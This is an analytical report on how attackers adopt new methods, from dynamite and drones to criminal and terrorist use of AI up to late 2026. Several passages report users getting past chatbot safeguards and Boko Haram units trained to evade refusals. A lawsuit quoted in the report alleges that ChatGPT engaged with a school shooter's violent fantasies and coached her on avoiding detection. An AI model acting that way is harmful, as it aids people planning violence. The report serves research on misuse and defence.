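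Adoption was slow at first and then sped up, as in the first half of an S-curve. Horowitz's table of adopters lists only five groups from 1982 to the end of 1992, 13 by the end of 2001, and another 27 from 2002 to mid-2006.

The effect of age is less certain than the effect of connections. Horowitz measured every group's age in 2006 instead of when it adopted suicide attacks, so Hezbollah, which began them in its first year, counts as 24 years old. A low age therefore partly means that a group formed when the method was already popular. Horowitz replies that even the early adopters tended to be young when they adopted it. That helps his case, but this evidence covers only adopters, not the young groups that never used the method.

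Links can also result from adoption, if groups decide to use a method and then look for a teacher. Horowitz accepts this possibility but argues that the need for a teacher shows how much the method depends on tacit knowledge. In that case, cutting off the teachers would slow the spread even if it did not reduce demand.

### Five methods compared

The five methods in the table differ greatly in how long they took to become common. The dates for common use are approximate, and the period for suicide bombing starts with the campaign in Lebanon that showed others what the method could do.

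| Method | Available | First notable attack | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | By 1881 | 1880s and 1890s |
| Suicide bombing | 1982–83, no new technology needed | 1982 | From about 2002 |
| Islamic State's commercial drones | About 2014 | 2016 | 2017 |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2019 | Growing among criminals, still rare in terrorist attacks |
| Ransomware | 1989 in crude form | 1989 | From about 2013 |

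#### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and anarchists went on to carry out hundreds of bombings around the world. The bombings spread by imitation in Bass's sense. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and these recruits carried out more bombings.

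Access to explosives mattered too. Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This may partly be coincidence, since factories and radical movements were both likely to be in industrial regions. But regulation did reduce bombings in Europe, as Hammes notes, while they continued for decades in the less regulated United States, where anarchists and unionists carried out 216 between 1867 and 1934. The curve for a weapon can therefore turn downwards, which Bass's model does not allow.

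#### Drones

In 1994 Aum Shinrikyo tried to spray sarin from a remote-controlled helicopter, but it crashed on the second attempt. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who had planned to fly model aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol, guided by a commercial GPS autopilot. Both plans depended on equipment that was awkward to adapt. By about 2014 companies such as DJI were selling cheap quadcopters that almost anyone could fly, and Islamic State began using drones for propaganda films and surveillance.

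Islamic State's first known successful drone attack came in October 2016, when a bomb disguised as a drone's battery killed two Kurdish fighters who had shot the drone down. Within months the group was using armed drones regularly. During one 24-hour period in 2017 it flew 70 drone missions and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving, according to Hammes. The first death came 22 years after Aum's helicopter, but only about two years after a suitable consumer product became available.

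Other groups learned from Islamic State and from one another. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) reports that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch adopted armed drones in mid-2023 with help from the Houthis, despite their ideological differences. In Syria, the drone unit of the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham played a key part in the group's capture of Damascus in 2024. Late that year, Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliate around Lake Chad. Specialists from Lake Chad later went to the Sahel, where another affiliate attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, reportedly using drones for surveillance.

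Groups also copy methods from wars they are not fighting in. The Russia–Ukraine war introduced drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot stop, and several groups in the Sahel now use them. These drones weaken the countermeasures of the competition phase. In 2018, 155 manufacturers already made counter-drone systems, but many of those systems rely on jamming.

Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important outside influence on whether a group innovates. The cases fit Horowitz's findings on suicide bombing, although Dass does not compare them with groups that had similar contacts but didn't use drones.

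#### Printed guns

Printed guns have spread more slowly. The first was the Liberator, which the American law student Cody Wilson released in 2013. It fired a single shot, and 15 of its 16 parts were printed, according to RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*. Later designs combined printed parts with ordinary hardware. The best known is the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon whose maker does not have to buy regulated gun parts.

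The available counts suggest rapid growth from a low level. According to ZME Science's *3d printed ghost guns on the rise*, seizures in New York State rose from 100 in 2019 to 637 in 2022. Police worldwide made 66 arrests linked to printed guns in 2022 and 108 in the first half of 2023. Some of the increase may come from police learning what to look for. Criminals who could assemble a gun from a kit also had less reason to print one. US agencies reported 19,273 suspected "ghost guns" in 2021, a category that includes untraceable weapons made without a printer.

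In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, with a homemade pistol that had a 3D-printed frame and silencer. *Printing Violence* (2025), by the campaign group Everytown, notes that many Americans first heard of such weapons through this attack. The attack succeeded, unlike the one in Halle, so it may encourage more imitation.

Terrorists' interest in printed guns has grown faster than their use of them. In 2022, analysts quoted in Prothom Alo's *Europe's police keep wary eye on threat from 3D-printed guns* thought interest among far-right activists might be limited. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, described the FGC-9 in January as widely used by far-right extremists and criminals, and reported that an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet was urging supporters to make it. But many of the terrorism cases are plots rather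 than completed attacks. In Leeds, prosecutors charged three men over a planned attack on an Islamic education centre after police found a printer and an FGC-9, according to CREST. GNET also describes a 20-year-old from Liverpool who had a printer and design manuals, though it was unclear whether he had tried to make the gun. Thirteen years after the Liberator, terrorists' use of printed guns could be about to rise quickly, or the guns could remain a weapon for people who cannot get an ordinary one.

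#### Ransomware

The first ransomware attack, in 1989, worked badly. Someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks containing a program that hid and scrambled the names of files, then told victims to send money to a post office box in Panama. Experts soon found how to undo the damage. In 1996 two cryptographers described how an attacker could use public-key encryption to lock data so that only the attacker could unlock it. Collecting the payment remained a problem because banks could trace or reverse a transfer.

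The idea behind the floppy disks was sound, but it depended on a second technology that nobody had yet invented. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, provided a way to collect money from strangers at a distance. In 2013 a program called CryptoLocker combined bitcoin with strong encryption, and many imitators followed. Developers later rented their programs to other criminals, so attackers no longer had to write code. The lag before CryptoLocker is 24 years counting from the floppy disks, but only four counting from bitcoin.

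### How a cybercrime grows into a business

Ransomware shows why counting users is not enough to explain the growth of a crime. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and examine six stages or influences on a new crime:

1. preconditions, meaning the infrastructure that makes the crime possible;
2. barriers to entry;
3. pathways to scaling up;
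4. bottlenecks that prevent scaling;
5. competition from other criminals and from defenders, who may be ineffective;
6. saturation, when something finally limits growth.

Ransomware needed anonymous digital payment before it could spread, and the skill required to write the program made it harder for attackers to start. Developers could reach more victims by renting the program to other attackers. The work of laundering the proceeds and negotiating with victims could still limit growth. Backups help defenders, but victims who pay finance further attacks. Growth would level off once most of the organisations able and willing to pay had either fallen victim or protected themselves.

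The bottleneck stage explains how a crime can stall at a very low level because one step doesn't scale. In the Bass model, growth slows only when few potential users remain. A gang might be able to find 1,000 vulnerable companies a month but have the staff to extort only ten. A tool that finds 10,000 would not increase its income. Staff are its binding constraint, the one limit that would change the number of attacks if it were eased. A tool that let the same staff extort 50 companies would increase the number of attacks fivefold.

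A shortage of capital is another reason for slow starts. Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, points out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must fund new products from its profits. A gang that starts with $10,000 and doubles its capital every year needs nearly seven years to afford a method that costs $1 million, but only a little over three if the cost falls to $100,000. Falling costs can therefore shorten the slow phase even if criminals become no more willing to experiment.

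Anderson and colleagues developed the stages from case studies and hoped the stages would help predict which new crimes would grow. The framework is more useful for finding out what is holding a crime back than for predicting when it will take off. Before 2009, an analyst could have seen that ransomware lacked a good payment system, but could not have predicted when somebody would invent one.

### Methods that never caught on

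Dynamite, suicide bombing, drones and ransomware are famous because they spread. Anyone who builds a theory on such cases will tend to conclude that early failure leads to later success, because historians rarely write about methods that failed once and disappeared. If attackers try 20 new methods, all 20 disappoint at first and five eventually spread, every success story will begin with a failure, even though only a quarter of the methods that disappointed at first went on to spread.

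Nobody has a full list of the methods that attackers tried and dropped, but some examples are known. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack received enormous publicity, yet no terrorist group has since made nerve gas a regular weapon. Islamic State workshops experimented with self-driving car bombs, according to Dass, but these have not become common either. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC reportedly tried to adopt suicide bombing and failed, even though the method was spreading elsewhere. Adversarial images, pictures subtly altered to fool image-recognition software, are another example.

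Civilian demand may partly explain why drones spread among attackers and nerve gas did not. Millions of customers wanted drones that were cheaper and easier to fly, so companies kept improving the product that terrorists would later use. No consumer market was making nerve gas easier to produce. Dynamite and printed guns also benefited from civilian demand for explosives and printers. But a method can spread without such demand, as suicide bombing did through groups that taught one another. Civilian demand is also not always enough, since companies have improved image recognition enormously without giving criminals much reason to attack it with adversarial images.

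These explanations come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known. A fairer test would start with every method that attackers were seriously discussing in a given year, record which had growing civilian markets or experienced teachers, and follow them all for a decade or more. Even then, some methods would be hard to classify. For example, someone listing failed terrorist technologies in 2000 could reasonably have included armed remote-controlled aircraft, because Aum's helicopter had crashed.

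## How hackers and fraudsters have taken up AI since 2022

Researchers have been able to follow the spread of generative AI among criminals almost from the start, because many criminals discuss it on forums. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hughes and colleagues give the fullest account of what happened next. They followed up their first sample of 97,895 forum threads with a second that runs to July 2026.

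The number of matching threads overstates criminals' interest, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers used a language model to sort the threads, and it labelled only 2,603 (2.7%) as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of those were irrelevant.

### Forum members try AI, 2022 to 2025

Until late 2024, developers regularly advertised "Dark AI" chatbots. Forum members asked for free copies, but few described any success. One group of developers soon left the market and told the forum that anyone could get results at least as good from ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also cite 2023 research that found 212 criminal AI services relied on just eight underlying services.

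Interest in Dark AI fell from early 2024, and members turned to getting round the safeguards of mainstream models. This worked at first, but from late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Open-weight models were an alternative that no company could monitor or update, but members found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards helped even though determined users could get past them. Repeated interruptions made it harder to build a criminal business around a chatbot, because such a business needs tools that work every day.

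Members who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly by replacing web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of a program had failed or what to ask the model to fix, and experienced members mocked some of their attempts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or to make malware harder to detect. Up to the end of 2025, AI therefore did little to lower the skill barrier on these forums and mostly helped people who already had the skills.

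People who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum sellers would have advertised a working AI product, because AI was fashionable and a real success would have earned them prestige. The researchers also saw plenty of discussion in the areas where AI did help. Their argument works well for people who sell tools to one another, but is weaker for a gang that writes its own software and has no customers.

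AI was most useful in spam and low-level fraud. Members used it to fill websites that earned advertising money, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and talk to more victims in romance scams. These schemes earned very little per page or per victim and already depended on automation. Even so, members spent a lot of time editing the output and keeping platforms from banning their accounts.

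Many of the hackers and fraudsters who have taken up AI don't seem to have become richer. Suppose a spammer earns $1 from each of 1,000 web pages. AI lets him produce 5,000, but his competitors do the same and the income per page falls to 20 cents. He still earns $1,000, while everyone else gets five times as much spam. Forum members reported falling returns, which they blamed partly on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

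Talk about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think the decline may be a sign of successful adoption, because members stopped asking for advice once they knew what to do. A falling number of threads can therefore mean that a method has failed or that it has become routine, and researchers can tell which only by reading the threads closely.

### Two more studies of criminals' conversations

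The forums studied in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) include several that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers began with 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They rated about a third of these conversations as technically advanced, so the people in their sample were probably more skilled than those Hughes and colleagues studied.

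The results were similar. The conversations mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six of them came up more than twice. Members talked more about legal products, especially ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which they considered less restrictive. Many assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would cooperate with the police, and some suspected that criminal AI services would steal their data or were traps. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, although a small core of innovators was adapting AI for scams.

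They propose the term "change retardants" for things that slow the spread of an innovation among criminals, such as contradictory information, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures. These deserve attention alongside the benefits that diffusion theory usually emphasises. Their evidence is limited because an unknown number of the forum members were probably undercover security analysts, and real criminals may have kept their best ideas private.

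The third study covered only fraud. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned the communities to six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
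|---|---|---|
| Technical tools and hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card and personal data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |

AI appeared in only 0.30% of the content, and 62% of the mentions came from the hacking community. Mentions rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. In the last two stages, the first mentions of AI came 18 months after the release in one and 27 months after it in the other.

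Those two delays are weak evidence of an adoption lag. They rest on eight mentions, some of which may come from the same thread. The two communities were also small, but that explains only part of the gap, since at the forum's average rate they would still have produced about 52 mentions between them. More importantly, the search counted talk about AI and could not detect its use. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a letter to a bank doesn't need to mention the chatbot when he later asks how to launder the money.

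### States, professional groups and the money lost to fraud

Forums reveal little about states and organised groups, so most public evidence about them comes from companies. In January 2025 Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which found that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to work faster, for example on research and fixing code, but had not gained new capabilities.

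In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its models as agents in an espionage campaign, which the company called the first reported case of its kind. The hackers mostly had the AI coordinate ordinary open-source tools. Dupont and colleagues note that the model's false statements made the hackers less effective, and Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal in which critics pointed to a high failure rate and questioned the gain in efficiency. Even by the critics' account, a state group had tried to hand over much of an intrusion to AI while forum members were mostly using it to write code and spam.

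Figures for fraud losses are also hard to interpret. Sundriyal and colleagues report that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Reported losses from all cyber-enabled crime were $16.6 billion in 2024. If that total stayed about the same in 2025, AI-enabled fraud accounted for roughly 5% of it.

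The true figure could be higher, because many victims never complain and others don't realise that a voice or photograph was fake. It could also be lower, since a victim may blame AI for a lie that a person told. The FBI counted some of these crimes under other headings in earlier years, so the 2025 figure cannot show how fast they are growing. Nor does it measure uplift, because criminals would have stolen some of the money without AI. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that scams using AI are larger in scale and more profitable. They add that this may reflect a small group of innovators. Scammers who were already successful may also be the ones who can afford new tools.

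Much of the $893 million in losses most likely went to people who don't use fraud forums, which would explain why hardly anyone on one such forum mentions AI when discussing how to carry out a fraud. Hughes and colleagues similarly thought that only more professional operations used deepfakes for commercial fraud. The forum members they studied discussed such deepfakes mainly as news.

### Coding assistants become normal in 2026

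In January 2026, forum members began to adopt Anthropic's Claude in large numbers for coding. Hughes and colleagues examined this change in their second sample, for which they read 575 threads. Legitimate programmers took up Claude widely at about the same time, so the criminals hardly lagged behind them. Both groups had apparently been waiting for a product good enough to be worth using.

Most of the new coding was still generic work for illegal businesses, such as building websites. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get useful results, and more experienced users complained about AI-written programs that had become hard to maintain. A typical member announced a finished project and then found that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software work fell, and one group of fraudsters discussed taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. Members mainly discussed using AI agents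 for routine administration and running fake accounts.

Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had caused major disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. Their data end on 10 July, and the tool that attracted the most attention that autumn appeared within weeks of that date.

### Autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software companies then issued security patches at record rates. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 22 September, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

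In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that month. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributed the rise to agentic offensive frameworks, which security professionals had developed to test their own defences. Martin reported that attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. The NCSC thought that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

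The best-known framework is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer released for free. Sources date the release to July (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026) or August (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026). The FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August, so attackers started using it within a few weeks. The developer said he was not responsible for others' crimes and withdrew the software on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate.

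The FBI's alert of 13 November, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes two of the most serious cases. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Other attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, according to Greig. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal passwords for AI services, then using those services for the computing they needed to steal more.

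Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports do not show how many.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, caused more alarm but much less damage, at least at first. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them with help from OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write working attacks before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited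 access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

Five days is too short to show that the flaws were harmless. Website owners also had an unusually strong warning, so their precautions may explain the lack of mass attacks better than any reluctance among attackers. Still, the episode fits the pattern of that autumn, when attackers were widely using AI against old weaknesses that organisations had neglected. The spectacular new flaws did not immediately draw attackers away from those easier targets.

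On 5 December the FBI extended its warning about Artex to AI-driven attacks in general, which it said had hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls Artex one example of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the work, and that the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been.

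### Did novices benefit?

The FBI said in November that Artex enables people with minimal technical expertise to run complex attacks on many targets at once. This is compatible with the forum studies' finding that AI mostly helped the skilled, because those studies concern a different kind of product. A forum member with a coding assistant had to design a program, test it and recognise its mistakes. Someone who downloads a finished framework can skip most of that work, just as earlier criminals could by buying a ready-made script.

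The FBI's statement also describes what the tool makes possible, and the known cases give little evidence of who has used it. State-backed hackers carried out one attack. Amazon's findings concern established groups, and the company thought smaller teams could now run several campaigns at once on a scale previously beyond them. This is a large gain for people who already knew how to attack a network. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, likewise said AI was helping "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" to find and exploit flaws. Novices may well be using Artex too, but nobody has published a count of users by skill.

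Safeguards seem to have hindered the autumn's attackers less than they had hindered forum members. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran Artex with Chinese models, especially the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family, which were capable enough and had no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. In 2025 forum members had complained that open models were too weak to be useful. Once cheap models could handle a routine intrusion, restrictions on the best commercial models protected only against attacks that needed those models.

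### How long was the lag?

AISI's tests show how quickly the underlying capability grew. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's small network. By 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the hardest network, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so.

The December test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the network was well protected, and both models did original security research to get in. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to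 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The adoption lag for AI-run intrusions depends heavily on which of these events it is measured from. The table dates attackers' regular use of AI from September 2026, when the rise reported by the NCSC began.

| Starting point | Date | Lag to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | Almost 4 years |
| Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign | November 2025 | 10 months |
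| First model to complete AISI's small network | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Free release of Artex | July or August 2026 | 1 or 2 months |

The longest figure mostly measures how long AI companies took to build models that could carry out an intrusion. ChatGPT could not do so in 2022, so attackers did not spend four years ignoring a tool that worked. The ten-month figure starts with the first public report that AI had run much of a real campaign, though few other attackers could have copied it then.

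Five months is a better estimate of the lag, but it is still flawed because AISI tested one of the strongest models in the world, whereas most Artex users relied on cheap ones. Ideally, the lag would be counted from the day a cheap, unrestricted model could first do the job, but nobody seems to have published that date. If it fell in the summer of 2026, attackers adopted the technology almost as soon as they could afford it. If cheap models were already good enough in the spring, attackers waited some months until somebody packaged the capability for them.

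On either account, attackers hesitated very little once a free, finished product existed. The lag for the abilities AISI reported in December has only just begun. The autumn attacks exploited known weaknesses and fell far short of the original research that the Astra models did in the test.

### More attacks, better detection or new labels?

Changes in what attackers do, what defenders notice, and how officials classify attacks probably all contributed to the autumn figures.

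Better detection is plausible because these frameworks are noisy. The FBI also told organisations what to look for, including network traffic containing the word "artex". Companies that checked their records after the November alert would have found attacks they had missed. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, and publicity must have attracted more of both. The count shows that the software spread quickly, but it doesn't measure how many criminals were using it.

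Detection cannot explain all of the increase, however, because Artex did not exist before the summer and its use in attacks has therefore grown from nothing. The NCSC, the FBI, Amazon and Microsoft all reported malicious use of such tools, and the cases include identifiable victims. Their reports are not fully independent, since agencies and companies share information and cite one another, but they do not all rely on one company's data.

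The possibility that older methods were simply relabeled as AI is harder to rule out. Criminals were already using automated tools to search the internet for weak systems, so an attack's speed alone does not prove that a language model was running it. The FBI also changed its wording. In November it called Artex a platform driven by a large language model, and three weeks later it wrote of attacks enabled by "Super Intelligence". By then, some people were quick to suspect AI. The timing of mid-November outages at Microsoft 365, several large American banks and other services invited speculation about Artex, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a connection, and several of the outages had ordinary technical causes.

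AI-assisted attacks can also rise sharply without an increase in total attacks. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 intrusions a month and use AI in 50 of them. If they switch to a new framework and use AI in 400, an agency will correctly report an eightfold rise in AI-assisted intrusions, although the number of victims has not changed. The NCSC said that the hacking tools run by the frameworks give a typical attacker nothing new, which is consistent with criminals using AI in some attacks they would have carried out anyway. But the agency also said that the frameworks themselves provide an uplift, so they may have made extra attacks possible.

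Japan's figures are the best evidence that AI-enabled attacks did not simply replace other attacks. Organisations had to report a breach whether or not AI was involved, so relabelling attacks as AI-enabled could not have raised the total. But a single attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports, and alarming news may have led organisations to report incidents more promptly. The figures also cover only 16 days in one country.

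There is therefore strong evidence that attackers now use AI regularly in intrusions, which counts as adoption under the definition used here. The evidence that AI has led them to carry out more intrusions is moderate, and comes largely from Japan and from the judgement of agencies that have not published their data. No comparable figures yet exist for the resulting harm. Comparing total losses from intrusions in late 2026 with those in the same months of 2025 would help to distinguish additional attacks from those that would have happened without AI.

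The autumn also exposed a weakness in using forums as an early warning. Hughes and colleagues expected any real breakthrough to produce a visible trade in tools and guides, and Sundriyal and colleagues suggested that the technical communities would discuss a new technology long before anyone used it for fraud. But Artex's developer gave it away on GitHub, a site programmers use for legitimate work, so attackers didn't need a criminal marketplace to get it. They were using it within weeks, which left forum researchers almost no time to notice.

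## How terrorists and lone attackers have used AI

Terrorists and lone attackers have used AI to make propaganda, to plan attacks and, in a few cases, to talk through their wish to kill. There is much less evidence about their use of AI than about hackers' use. It comes from court cases, police statements, extremists' own output and interviews with former fighters. Some of the best-known cases may not count as terrorism, because the attacker had no clear political aim.

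### Propaganda and translation

Islamic State's Afghan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim major attacks in March and May 2024. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, a GNET article (Wells, 2025), notes that such bulletins never became an established method. Islamic State supporters produced most of the other AI material linked to the group, including images and translations of its weekly newspaper.

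The far right has used AI more widely. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, a xenophobic song with AI-generated vocals called on listeners to "hunt them down". CREST reports that AI-made protest posters from a new TikTok account reached 57,000 views, and that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism linked the posters' spread to networks of bots.

In its review of 2024, Europol described "unprecedented levels" of AI-generated propaganda (reported by Bielby in *Europol warns of online cult communities and ‘unprecedented levels’ of AI-generated propaganda*). But Wells cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities that found AI-generated content in only about 2% of their posts on X from January to May 2025. Both findings can be true, because even a small share is a record if earlier levels were close to zero.

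Volunteers with ordinary software could already draw posters and translate newspapers, which a search engine can't do. AI made the work faster and cheaper. Wells found little evidence that the total amount of extremist material had surged, or that AI-made material had more effect on its audience.

### Encouragement by a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a chatbot "girlfriend" he had created with the Replika app. A court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to nine years in prison.

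The chatbot Sarai responded sympathetically to Chail, which a search engine could not have done, although another person online could have. His plan needed no technical help. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, still knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed a planned attack with the attacker. He acknowledged that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might mean the issue was "overblown", according to LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used*. That December, a GNET article questioned the evidence behind Hall's warning that chatbots could radicalise people.

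In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned her account months earlier over conversations linked to potential violence but had not told the police, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report *Killer Apps*. After the ban, she opened another account. In chat logs quoted in a lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence and coached her on how to avoid detection, according to AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

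The people suing OpenAI chose which logs to quote, and the company had not commented when AP published its story. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT joined in the fantasies and tailored its advice to what she said about her banned account. A search engine could have found general privacy advice, but it would not have done either of those things.

Similar conversations appear in criminal cases unrelated to terrorism. Massachusetts prosecutors say a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026).

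### Planning and research on targets

In January 2025 a man died by suicide in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In June 2025 New York police arrested a suspect accused of throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. The suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. A search engine would probably have been as useful in both cases. Wells concluded that AI had not given an attacker anything hard to get by other means in any of the public cases he examined.

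One of those cases was in Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. He had spent months using a chatbot to refine his manifesto and his plan. A search engine could not have edited the manifesto for him, but a knife attack doesn't require a polished manifesto or an elaborate plan.

Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it. They have released too little information to show what the AI contributed. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

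Public accounts of these cases contain little about research on targets, so the best evidence comes from tests. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. In less than 12 hours, all four produced plans with specific targets, locations and times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them feasible.

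GAO found that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. However, GAO had no comparison group, and its investigators were professionals who could recognise a workable plan. A teenager working alone might save less time or miss a mistake.

Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, and ASIS International reports that the models refused only 57%. AI companies often reply that such tests involve outdated models. Google objected to CCDH's December 2025 tests on these grounds, and OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", according to The Guardian's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* (2026). GAO tested four services a few months later. Its requests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators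 got past them with common techniques.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The strongest evidence of organised use comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. In July 2026 she reported that both factions had set up specialist AI units. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes how these units managed accounts and subscriptions, put commanders' questions to chatbots and passed the answers down. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots.

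Foreign jihadists trained the Islamic State faction's commanders to use AI between 2023 and 2025, and one session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Suicide bombing and drones had spread through the same kind of person-to-person teaching. Trainees learned to get around refusals and to switch accounts when a company blocked one.

Former members said they had used AI to identify captured weapons, make explosives more powerful and review attacks afterwards. One said his group had learned from it that sending 20 fighters sometimes made more sense than sending 200. In AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* (2026), Juelich said the fighters had long had the internet and experienced commanders, but step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new. A chatbot was probably better than a search engine for these users.

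Fighters who used AI still needed practice. Some who had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film asked AI how to jump the army's trenches the same way. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder.

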